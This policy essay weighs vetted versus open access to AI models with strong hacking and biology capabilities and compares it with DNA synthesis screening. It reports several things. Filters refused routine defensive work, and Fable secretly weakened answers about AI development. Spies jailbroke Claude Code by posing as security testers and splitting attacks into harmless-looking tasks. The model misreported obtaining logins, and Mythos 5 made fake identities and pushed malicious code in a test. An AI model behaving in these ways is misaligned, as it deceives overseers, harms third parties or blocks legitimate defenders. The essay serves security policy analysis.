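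Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool sold only to professional testers, gives some idea of what a restriction would have achieved. Microsoft says that criminals used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years, and that one was used in the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service. Still, Sophos found Cobalt Strike less often than Metasploit in 2019, and Heppner suggests that restricting its sale made it harder to build other tools on it. In 2023 its owner, Fortra, began a campaign against illegal copies with Microsoft and a health-sector group. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports the company's own figure from two years later. The restriction often failed to keep criminals out, but it had some effect, and Fortra later regained some control.

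The comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways. Criminals can't crack a hosted model because they never receive a copy, although they can steal an account. Also, most Metasploit exploits were for flaws that attackers already knew about. The restricted models can find unknown flaws and write exploits for them, so Moore's defence that Metasploit was never first doesn't apply to these models.

### What strict filters cost security staff

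When Claude Fable 5 launched in June, its filters passed cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and security professionals complained almost at once. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team told followers that Fable refused tasks as innocuous as reading a blog post, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026). Matt Suiche, who works at an AI security start-up, found that asking for secure code triggered the filter. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, tried routine incident response, detection and basic forensics, and Fable passed these tasks to Opus, according to CSO Online's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026).

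Anthropic said that the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is compatible with the complaints because most people don't use Claude for security work. A filter could catch nearly every security task and still affect fewer than 5% of sessions. The testers' informal reports include no counts, so they show that the filters caught ordinary defensive work but not how often. Fortune (2026) reported that even Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Suiche found the strictness understandable and thought it better to start strict and relax the filters later.

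Fable also limited its help, without telling users, when it classified their work as the development of advanced AI models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the limit visible, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Somebody who gets a deliberately weakened answer may trust it instead of applying for an exemption or trying another model, as they could after a refusal.

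Verification is supposed to spare honest users these burdens, but it adds others. Each company runs its own checks, so George Liu, who describes his application in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, enrolled with OpenAI and then applied to Anthropic. His enrolment shows that these programmes don't exclude everyone outside a large institution. But a self-employed penetration tester cannot join Anthropic's Red Team tier, whatever their record, because it admits only organisations.

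Small teams also face a price barrier, which vetting doesn't address. In SecurityWeek's *Industry Reactions to Claude Fable 5*, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress describes a "security poverty line", below which organisations can't afford good tools, and says Fable is too expensive for them. Open-weight models avoid the fee, but someone still has to pay for the computers and know how to run the models.

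### When Hugging Face could not use the filtered models

The best practical example for open access is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the company wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company's team first tried Claude Opus and Fable, but filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI did in hours what usually takes days. In it, the company complains that the providers' filters blocked the defenders while no usage policy bound the attacker.

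Permission for incident response, which Anthropic now offers in its lowest tier, might have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had obtained it beforehand. The incident therefore supports enrolling defenders before an emergency as well as opening models to everyone. But an exemption would not have kept the attack data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company, as using a local model did. Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, says the incident is not an argument against safety measures.

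The attack is also weak evidence that criminals can ignore access controls, because the attackers were OpenAI's own models. Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks told SecurityWeek that Fable's filters can stop an opportunist but probably not an attacker with time and money.

Some attackers may not need the restricted model. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a Prague company matched Anthropic's few verifiable results with a much smaller model by improving the harness, the software that gives a model tools and directs its work. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* describes a test by the security company Semgrep in which other models searched the files where Mythos had found two flaws, and none found either one. Both findings can hold if a skilled team can make up for a weaker model, in which case restrictions mainly hold back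 attackers who lack that skill.

### Privacy, missing documents and the wrong country

An identity check links a person's legal name to everything they ask the AI. A security researcher's record may include flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and a company's may show which of its systems are weak. Anyone who breaks into the developer's files, or can legally demand them, could read these records.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raises the concern that the government might see such data, noting that Anthropic keeps Fable data for 30 days and that the June executive order also mentions 30 days. That link is weak, because the order lets officials examine a new model before release but does not give them customers' prompts. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity to the government, which it made to end the export controls, is a better reason for concern. Researchers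 who test attacks may reasonably wonder whether a classifier will mistake their work for malicious activity.

Zuckerberg proposes a private mode in which even Meta could not see what a user asks its AI. This would answer the privacy objection, but it is hard to reconcile with his proposal that AI companies should help the police identify people who misuse their models, because a company that can't see the conversations has little to report.

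Some people can't pass an identity check. Anthropic accepts individuals only with a government photo ID, which refugees may have lost and stateless people may never have had. Researchers who publish under a pseudonym because they fear their government or a software maker's lawyers have to reveal their name to a foreign company. A developer could judge such people by their published work instead, but someone would have to read it, and accepting pseudonyms would make it easier for expelled users to return.

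An applicant's nationality can matter as much as their documents. In the spring of 2026, India was seeking access to Claude Mythos to protect its critical infrastructure. The Indian Express article *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* suggested that the country might be safer with more open-source resources. The June order, which forced Anthropic to switch off its models in a single evening, strengthened that argument, because no foreign government can remotely switch off a model that an Indian team has downloaded.

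Outside researchers also can't check a developer's claims about a model they can't use, as Intel 471's *How Much Does Anthropic's Mythos Change Enterprise Security* pointed out. General release would solve this, but so would narrower measures. Bruce Schneier calls for independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for academics and civil-society groups in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge. What Comes Next May Push Us Beyond* (2026).

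### Openness depends on quick repairs

If everyone gets a tool that finds flaws, the outcome depends on how fast people can fix them. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) expects defenders to gain in the end, especially with phones, browsers and major internet services, which are easy to patch. Cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are harder to patch, and the essay warns of perhaps a few years of constant hacks. Moore, who made Metasploit, now describes flaws in systems that will never get a patch as permanent skeleton keys, according to runZero's *The shadow era AI, exploits, and cybersecurity's 90s comeback*. He no longer thinks patching after the fact is enough, though he still wants defenders to adopt the attackers' AI tools.

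Figures that vendors gave SecurityWeek suggest how large the gap is. One cited a median of 43 days to install a patch, and another said that Mythos Preview had turned a published flaw into a working exploit in less than a day. Roger Grimes of the training company KnowBe4 saw "no downsides" to Fable's public release, yet he predicted a huge rise in exploited flaws for two or three years before software became safer. That rise could do considerable harm to hospitals and other organizations attacked during those years.

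History supports the long-term optimism. *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (Elze, 2026) describes a time when anyone could find browser exploits in Metasploit and criminals rented attack kits cheaply. The industry overcame those attacks largely by redesigning software, removing vulnerable browser plug-ins and switching firewalls on by default. Attackers then moved to other weaknesses. Elze expects something similar with AI, but redesigning software takes much longer than releasing a model.

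Open-source maintainers have to do many of the repairs, and their views differ. Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained the widely used library libxml2, refused to keep reported flaws secret until an agreed date. According to LWN, he preferred to publish them immediately and fix them when somebody had time, like any other bug. He wanted to free volunteers from deadlines that mostly benefit others, which is a different aim from giving everyone attack tools. A contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) warned that the volume of fixes may overwhelm reviewers even if companies pay the maintainers.

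In biology, the argument's central step fails because defenders can't deploy a fix quickly. A software company can send a fix to millions of devices overnight, but protecting people with a vaccine requires scientists to develop and test it, factories to produce it, and people to take it. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which broke records for speed, took most of a year to reach the public. Open models might help scientists work faster, but an outbreak would spread in the meantime.

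Zuckerberg is more cautious about biological risks than about hacking. He wants AI companies to keep reducing these risks in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious harm, perhaps because there is little money in it. Another possible reason is that the work requires expertise, which a capable model could supply. He says the strategy should change if harmful cases emerge. That could work for a model on Meta's servers, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

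## How well vetting separates legitimate from malicious users

Supporters of access lists and supporters of open models make opposite guesses about how many attackers vetting keeps out. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a figure that would settle this. The arithmetic of screening still shows which errors are likely to matter most, and two real attacks show how malicious people can look trustworthy.

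### What a check can establish

Access programmes check up to five things about an applicant:

| Check | Typical evidence | What it can establish | Who can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Passport, live selfie | The applicant is a particular real person | A criminal who uses their own name |
| Affiliation | Business registration, company email address | The applicant represents an organisation that exists | A dishonest employee, or the owner of a front company |
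| Competence | Certificates, credits for finding flaws | The applicant can do the work | A skilled attacker |
| Purpose | A description of the planned work | The stated plan fits the applicant | Anyone with a plausible story |
| Authorisation | The system owner's permission, or the applicant's word that they have it | The owner agreed to a test | A tester who also attacks other systems |

An identity check can fail when a victim completes it on the attacker's behalf. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that sent victims to a copy of a verification page. The copy passed everything they entered to the real page, so the victims verified their own identities and the criminals took over the verified session. The same trick could in principle work against an AI developer's identity check.

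Attackers may have genuine credentials too. One extortionist in the same report claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Payments like these would look good on an application. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking and found that technical skill no longer distinguishes the most dangerous attackers from the rest. The most dangerous attackers are better at getting AI models and tools to work together, a skill that no certificate measures.

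The description of purpose comes closest to showing intent, but it covers only what the applicant says when applying. A tester who was honest on the form may lose a job, run up debts or come under pressure from a government a year later.

In biology, intent can stay unclear even when the developer reads the work. One researcher in Anthropic's September report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a dual-use question, how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the account but does not claim that this researcher, or any other scientist in its five biology cases, meant harm.

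Anthropic concludes that filters can't reliably identify intent in this kind of work, and that developers can safely offer the strongest biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. Its cases support the first point better than the second, because a developer that can't infer intent from thousands of messages is unlikely to infer it from an application form.

An application can add context, though. Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant proposal to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The proposal suggested the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute, and this combination led Anthropic to investigate further. But affiliation is only a rough guide. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most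 of them ordinary civilian science. Banning everyone with such an affiliation would mainly have excluded harmless work.

Applicants may be sincere about the purpose of their work and still be wrong. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which developed biological weapons, employed thousands of researchers. According to Anthropic's report, most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal.

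Several weak checks can add up to a strong one if their errors are independent, but real checks tend to fail together. Suppose that five checks each stop half of malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 1% of honest ones. If their errors were independent, the five together would stop 97% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuse about 5% of honest ones. But a spy who works undercover at a genuine testing company has a real passport, employer, skills and clients, and can pass all five.

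### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 people apply to an access programme and 10 are malicious. If vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest, the programme admits one malicious user and about 9,490 legitimate ones, and turns away about 500 legitimate applicants.

Vetting has cut the share of malicious users from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. But the developer has refused around 55 legitimate applicants for every malicious one it stopped, so a refusal is very weak evidence that somebody is dangerous.

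If attackers hijack 0.1% of the admitted accounts each year, that adds nine or ten hostile users, compared with the one the screening missed.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examines a similar problem for US security agencies that use lie detectors to screen their staff. If 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, 95% to 99.5% of those who fail the test are innocent. If half of 10,000 criminal suspects are guilty, 83% to 98% of those who fail are guilty. The test is equally accurate in both groups, but spies are rare among employees. The council found that this rarity matters much more than the test's accuracy or how strictly examiners score it.

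The council's figures also suggest that the invented ones are optimistic. The council assumed a test more accurate than a polygraph is likely to be in practice. With 20 serious offenders among 10,000 employees, such a test would have to flag about 1,600 innocent people (16%) to catch 16 of the offenders. Document checks work differently from polygraphs, and may do better against a careless impostor but worse against one who has prepared for a year.

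A wrongful refusal usually does less damage in an access programme than in a security agency, where it can end a career, because rejected applicants can still use the public models. This is a reason to tolerate more wrongful refusals, although Hugging Face's experience in July shows that a refusal during an emergency can be harmful.

The results change with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Malicious users admitted | Legitimate applicants refused | Accounts hijacked per year |
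|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 500 | 9.5 |
| 100 malicious applicants instead of 10 | 10 | 495 | 9.4 |
| Vetting stops only half of the malicious applicants | 5 | 500 | 9.5 |
| Vetting stops 99% but wrongly rejects 20% | 0.1 | 1,998 | 8.0 |
| Hijackers succeed a tenth as often | 1 | 500 | 0.9 |
| Everyone who fails may try once more | 1.9 | 25 | 10.0 |

Under these assumptions, the stricter checks turn away about 1,500 more legitimate people and keep out, on average, less than one additional malicious user. Better account security prevents eight or nine hijackings a year without rejecting anyone for lack of paperwork. This supports OpenAI's rule that individual members must use a physical security key. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, members who don't comply keep ChatGPT but return to standard access. But if malicious users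 make up 1% of applicants rather than 0.1%, the screening misses about as many of them as hijacking adds. A permission that makes a model much better at hacking may well attract more malicious applicants.

The last row of the table is relevant to Anthropic's rule that rejected applicants may try again after seven days. If the second decision is independent of the first, allowing a second attempt lets in nearly all honest applicants but almost doubles the number of malicious ones who get in. In practice, an honest applicant who lacks a document will probably fail again, while an impostor may have learned what to fix.

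Counting hostile users can also mislead, because some keep their access for much longer than others. An undetected impostor has access for all 52 weeks of the year. Nine or ten hijackings add up to more than that only if they last longer than about five and a half weeks on average. In one case that Anthropic describes, attackers used a stolen key for roughly three weeks. If every hijacking lasted that long, they would total about 28 weeks of access, roughly half the impostor's total. A developer can therefore greatly reduce the harm from stolen accounts by finding them quickly.

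Vetting mostly removes careless and poorly equipped applicants. If it stops nine out of ten malicious applicants, the one who gets in is probably among the most capable. If that person works for a state, vetting may prevent much less than 90% of the harm.

### Would a circle of 50 be safer?

If the developer admits only 50 of the people who passed the checks, the chance that the group includes a malicious user is about 1 in 190. At the same hijacking rate as before, attackers would take over one of the 50 accounts about once every 20 years. The developer could also examine 50 people far more closely than 10,000. But about 9,940 legitimate applicants would not get access, about twenty times as many as open application would wrongly refuse.

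However, the fifty or so initial members of Project Glasswing were organisations. If each of 50 organisations gave the permission to 75 people, the limit in Anthropic's Red Team tier, there would be 3,750 accounts and nearly four hijackings a year. Attackers would probably also try harder to hijack accounts at well-known companies if those accounts had access to the strongest models. A short list of partners is much safer only if each partner keeps its own list of users short and protects their accounts well.

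### The spies who posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

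The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were carrying out defensive tests. They also broke each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It found weak points, wrote exploits, collected logins and sorted through stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. It also mistakenly claimed to have obtained working logins, so the operators had to check its results.

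This failure happened before Anthropic opened its access programmes. The operators claimed to work for a security firm, and nobody had asked them to prove it. A business check would have stopped a group that had only a cover story, but Anthropic describes this one as well resourced, and a state can supply genuine documents.

Anthropic noticed the group because the attack went on for so long. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them. Monitoring caught the attack, which the model had missed, only after some of the intrusions had succeeded.

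If the group had belonged to a programme for penetration testers, the warning signs would have been harder to interpret. It mostly used the same open-source programs as legitimate testers, and a real test may also involve days of scanning. The choice of targets would be more revealing, because a firm with a contract to test one bank has no obvious reason to scan a foreign ministry. Anthropic's published checklist for red teams doesn't include which systems they will test. With a list of those systems, the company could look for activity on any others. OpenAI says it already compares GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour with what the user is authorised to do, but it hasn't reported how often this catches misuse.

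### The anthrax letters

The 2001 anthrax letters raise a harder problem, because the main suspect's job required access to the dangerous material. That autumn, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax bacteria to targets in the United States. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) counts 22 cases of the disease, five of them fatal.

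The FBI attributed the attack to Bruce Ivins, a government scientist who studied anthrax at Fort Detrick, a US Army base in Maryland, but no court tried the case. *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11* (Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan, 2011) reported that he maintained his innocence until his suicide in 2008.

A central part of the FBI's evidence was a flask of anthrax that Ivins controlled. At the FBI's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the scientific evidence. It agreed that the letters contained mainly the Ames strain, which laboratories use for research. But the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reported that this evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. David Relman, the committee's vice chair, told KUNC (2011) that the evidence supported a link between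 the letters and the flask but did not definitively demonstrate one. The committee did not clear Ivins or assess the rest of the FBI's case.

If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, better checks on identity, employer or skill would not have helped. His identity and job were genuine, and he had a legitimate reason to handle anthrax. The case is weak evidence about vetting if the FBI was wrong. Either way, one attack can't show how often trusted scientists turn to violence. It does suggest how much harm one of them could do, and why an institution that grants access should keep track of what people take and use afterwards.

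### Why vetting needs monitoring

OpenAI tells applicants on its form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that asking for identification and a professional purpose is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The company relies on these checks alongside its other cyber safeguards.

The analyst Avivah Litan made a similar argument in April 2025 about an earlier OpenAI scheme, which verified organisations that used its models through software. She told IT Brew (2025) that criminals can take over a machine where somebody is already logged in, so developers also need to monitor each account for abnormal behaviour. A physical security key makes it much harder to log in as somebody else, but it may not stop an intruder who takes over after the real user has logged in.

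Developers can make abnormal behaviour easier to spot by narrowing what counts as normal. OpenAI tells organisations to use a workspace reserved for internal security work, with no traffic from their own customers. In such a workspace, a sudden stream of requests about someone else's network should stand out.

Monitoring produces false alarms too. In the invented example, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of honest users each year would raise about 95 false alarms, while there would be about ten hostile users to find. These alarms are easier to resolve than doubts about an application, because the developer can examine what the user did and ask for an explanation.

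Vetting also makes monitoring more effective. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform that the chikungunya request came through. Anthropic reports that the operator returned within days and was soon using subscriptions registered to new identities. Checking passports and company records makes each new identity harder to obtain, so a ban is more likely to last.

Vetting becomes dangerous when a developer relies on it and relaxes every other safeguard. The National Research Council warned that polygraph screening could create a false sense of security and lead agencies to neglect other precautions. Vetted access deliberately relaxes one precaution, the filters, so the users with the fewest filters need the closest monitoring.

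Vetting users also doesn't prevent a model from going beyond an honest user's instructions. During a British government test in July, for example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to the software-hosting site GitHub, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

### What nobody has measured

No AI access programme appears to have published how many malicious applicants it admits or how many legitimate ones it refuses. Anthropic came closest in an earlier version of its programme's help page, where it said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and was trying to do so less often, but gave no rate.

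Figures on banned accounts can't measure how well vetting separates legitimate from malicious users. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. These accounts came from its users in general, not from a group that had passed a particular check, and nobody knows how many attackers Anthropic missed.

One encouraging result in the September report is that the malicious hacking cases Anthropic investigated all involved models weaker than Fable and Mythos. Effective restrictions could explain this, but so could a failure to detect the most careful attackers. The report covers the months before Anthropic widened access in October, so it provides little evidence about the larger programme.

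A developer could measure wrongful refusals fairly easily by having a second team review a random sample of rejected applications in depth, then publish how many decisions the team reversed.

Impostors are much harder to count because they are rare. If auditors examined 500 randomly chosen members and found no impostors, they could be 95% confident only that impostors made up less than about 0.6% of members. In a programme of 9,491 people, there could still be more than 50.

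A better method is to send in fake applicants, as researchers have done with DNA suppliers and with firms that set up shell companies. If 50 testers applied with false stories and the programme stopped 45, the true rate at which it stops that kind of impostor would probably lie between 78% and 97%. The developer could repeat the test after each change to its rules. The result would apply only to the deceptions the testers tried, and a foreign intelligence service might have better ones.

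Vetting may also deter some attackers from applying at all, and neither method would detect that effect. The National Research Council thought that even a lenient polygraph programme might deter some spies, but would deter fewer if it became widely known that nobody failed. For the same reason, a developer might hesitate to publish a poor result, but it could still give the figures to an outside auditor, who could judge whether the checks are good enough for the capability they protect.

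## What DNA synthesis screening shows

Researchers have already sent fake customers to companies that make DNA to order. A biologist uploads a genetic sequence as text, and the supplier builds the molecule and mails it. Short pieces arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length ones take about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) from EBRC, a research consortium for engineering biology. The same service could help somebody build a virus. In 2002, scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA without starting from live virus. Some suppliers have screened their orders for about twenty years.

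### How a supplier checks an order

Suppliers check the product and the buyer separately. In sequence screening, which is the product check, software compares the ordered sequence with the genomes of dangerous organisms and with large public databases to find the closest match. If the match is harmless, the order goes ahead. If it belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin, a specialist reviews it.

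Five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a screening protocol, which Epstein, Williams and Sharkey describe in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026). Each customer gives an institution, a delivery address and contact details, and the supplier checks the customer's name against national databases. Anyone who orders a regulated sequence must also say what it is for, and the supplier verifies that customer independently. A specialist then accepts the order, accepts it subject to further review of the customer, or rejects it.

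Suppliers also look for warning signs, such as a purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job title or an unusual payment method. If a university group orders part of a dangerous virus, the supplier can call the university's biosafety officer, who oversees work with hazardous organisms and can confirm that the project exists. Under US guidance, a supplier that still has doubts should contact the FBI.

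Sequence screening checks the request, much as a safeguard classifier does, while customer screening is the closer parallel to vetted access. Since 2023, US guidance has linked the two. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity, but they need to establish a legitimate purpose only if the order contains a "sequence of concern", meaning one that contributes to disease or toxicity. This resembles Wybitul's proposal for AI, in which the category of the answer determines what the user has to prove. Most customers never have to show a legitimate purpose, but if the software misses a sequence of concern, the supplier won't ask for one.

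A DNA supplier also considers whether the customer should receive the particular sequence ordered. A good reason to order one toxin gene doesn't give a laboratory access to all the others, whereas Anthropic's approval covers every task in a tier.

Screening still relies on subjective judgement of the customer. The consortium's 2024 protocol recommends checking that the customer seems knowledgeable and consistent. That should catch a bluffer, but a trained virologist with bad intentions would pass. The check also requires expensive staff, whose time became a larger share of the cost of each order as the price of DNA fell. Suppliers therefore gain more from skipping it than they once did.

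### Twenty years of mostly voluntary rules

In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name and the address of a London house to buy a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome. The story embarrassed the industry and led to calls for regulation.

Suppliers then argued about how much checking they could afford. In 2009 two of the largest, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed automatically comparing orders with a preselected, continually updated list of dangerous sequences, with no human review. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough than what many companies already did. After criticism they dropped the idea within months and helped to found the consortium, whose protocol requires human review. So the industry raised its own standard, at least among companies that cared about their reputation.

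HHS, the US health department, issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Some commenters had asked for a shared list of approved customers, but HHS thought this impractical because suppliers would have to reveal their customers to one another and constantly update the list. It also declined to give rejected customers a right of appeal, on the grounds that companies may refuse orders for many reasons anyway.

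In its revised 2023 guidance, HHS extended its recommendations to resellers, research institutions and makers of benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the customer's laboratory. HHS also recommended that everyone who passes on a sequence of concern verify the recipient and keep a record of the transfer. People can pass AI answers to colleagues in the same way, usually without keeping a record.

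California passed a law in 2022 requiring its state university system to draw up guidance on buying from suppliers with safeguards. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI began the federal move from voluntary guidance to requirements. It led to a 2024 framework that required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened, although suppliers only had to attest that they did. President Trump withdrew the AI order in January 2025. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* recounts that he signed another order that May, giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They took 18 months, and in the meantime it was unclear which rules applied. Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* on 2 October that the old framework's stricter second stage was due in eleven days and that the promised guidance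 on how to meet it had not appeared.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026. It is much tougher, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers and report flagged orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test both the screening software and the suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be shut out for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff that checks on individuals can't provide.

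| Rule | What it asks about customers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium protocol, 2009 | Identity; purpose for regulated sequences | Promise by members |
| US guidance, 2010 | Identity, warning signs, follow-up questions | Voluntary |
| US guidance, 2023 | Proof of legitimacy for all sequences of concern | Voluntary |
| US framework, 2024 | Much the same, attested by the supplier | Condition of federal funding, in doubt from 2025 |
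| UK guidance, 2024 | Similar, with customer details renewed every 18 months | Voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed 2025 | Proof of legitimacy for sequences of concern | Would bind all suppliers in the EU |
| US policy, November 2026 | Verification, with outside tests of suppliers | Condition of federal funding, with penalties; full force in October 2027 |

A renewal rule like the British one would also help AI programmes keep up with changes in an approved user's job or employer.

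The new American policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Congress has two bills that could close the gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) says the Senate bill, from January, would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. The House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next session.

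The proposed Biotech Act would make screening mandatory for anyone selling synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect it to be adopted in 2027. In June 2026 the proposal still had to be translated into all EU languages before formal scrutiny could begin, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*.

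### Thirty-eight suppliers and a false customer

The best evidence on how well voluntary screening works comes from *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026). The researchers ordered pieces of DNA from 38 suppliers. The pieces came from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and in some orders also from the gene for the poison ricin. The screening practices they tested date from October 2023, according to an article carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The results first became public in 2024.

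The team disguised the sequences only lightly, so a supplier following the US guidance of the time should still have recognised them. The customer's details should also have raised suspicion. The name on the orders was a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology, and the delivery address was the office of a non-profit with no laboratory. Law enforcement knew about the test. The researchers counted how many suppliers shipped and how many asked for proof of a legitimate purpose.

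Thirty-six of the 38 providers shipped pieces of the influenza virus. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that the 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. Only one of the 36 asked for evidence from a third party, such as a biosafety officer. It asked because it had noticed the ricin, and it sent the influenza pieces without comment.

Several weeks after law enforcement was due to speak to the suppliers, the team ordered again from eight American companies outside the consortium, this time with no disguise. All eight shipped, and none verified the customer's identity.

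Several consortium members told the researchers that their software had caught the controlled sequences in the first round. They had shipped the orders anyway because each piece was legal and harmless by itself, and US law covers the intact sequence but not the pieces. They also cannot see what a customer buys from other suppliers. Some added that if they delayed legal orders to ask for authorisation, customers would go to a less careful competitor. This account comes from Edison and colleagues, but it is more believable because it doesn't help their case against the screening software.

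If the companies are right, their sequence screening worked, but they never began screening the customer. The test can't show how often this happened, because suppliers that detected nothing and suppliers that detected a hazard without saying so both sent a parcel. A test of an AI access programme using false applicants would therefore need to record what the staff noticed as well as what they decided. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a broader study of DNA suppliers planned by EBRC, which would use customers with different attributes and sequences with different levels of risk to examine customer checks, sequence checks and follow-up questions.

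Turning DNA into a live virus takes further skill, and Edison and colleagues think the 1918 strain would be unlikely to cause a pandemic today because related modern strains give people some immunity. In their article, they also promote SecureDNA, a free screening system that grew out of the MIT Media Lab, where they work. Neither point explains why eight companies sent undisguised pieces of a well-known virus to an office.

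Entry tests didn't prevent this either. A company has to demonstrate its screening to join the consortium, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) noted that members did not have to take the test again. NIST's planned tests of suppliers should help.

Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that suppliers don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but that nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. His team proposes that the government regulate the pieces of DNA and keep the register of legitimate researchers and projects. A researcher would enter the sequences they need, describe the project and get a digital certificate to upload with the order. The supplier's software could verify the certificate instantly. This is a form of delegated vetting. It avoids HHS's objection to a list of approved customers, because suppliers would not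 have to share their customers' names with competitors.

### Suppliers that do not screen

A customer refused by one supplier can try another. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have a screening mechanism that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. But Edison and colleagues found that even consortium members shipped orders that screening should have stopped, so screening across the market is unlikely to be much better than it looks.

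Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. With 700 suppliers, that could still leave up to 140 that don't. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) therefore sets a second goal of "strategic ambiguity", which means that companies and governments should disclose little enough that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. But honest customers need to know what documents to prepare. A supplier could publish its document requirements without disclosing what its screening software misses, though someone who can place cheap trial orders may find those gaps anyway.

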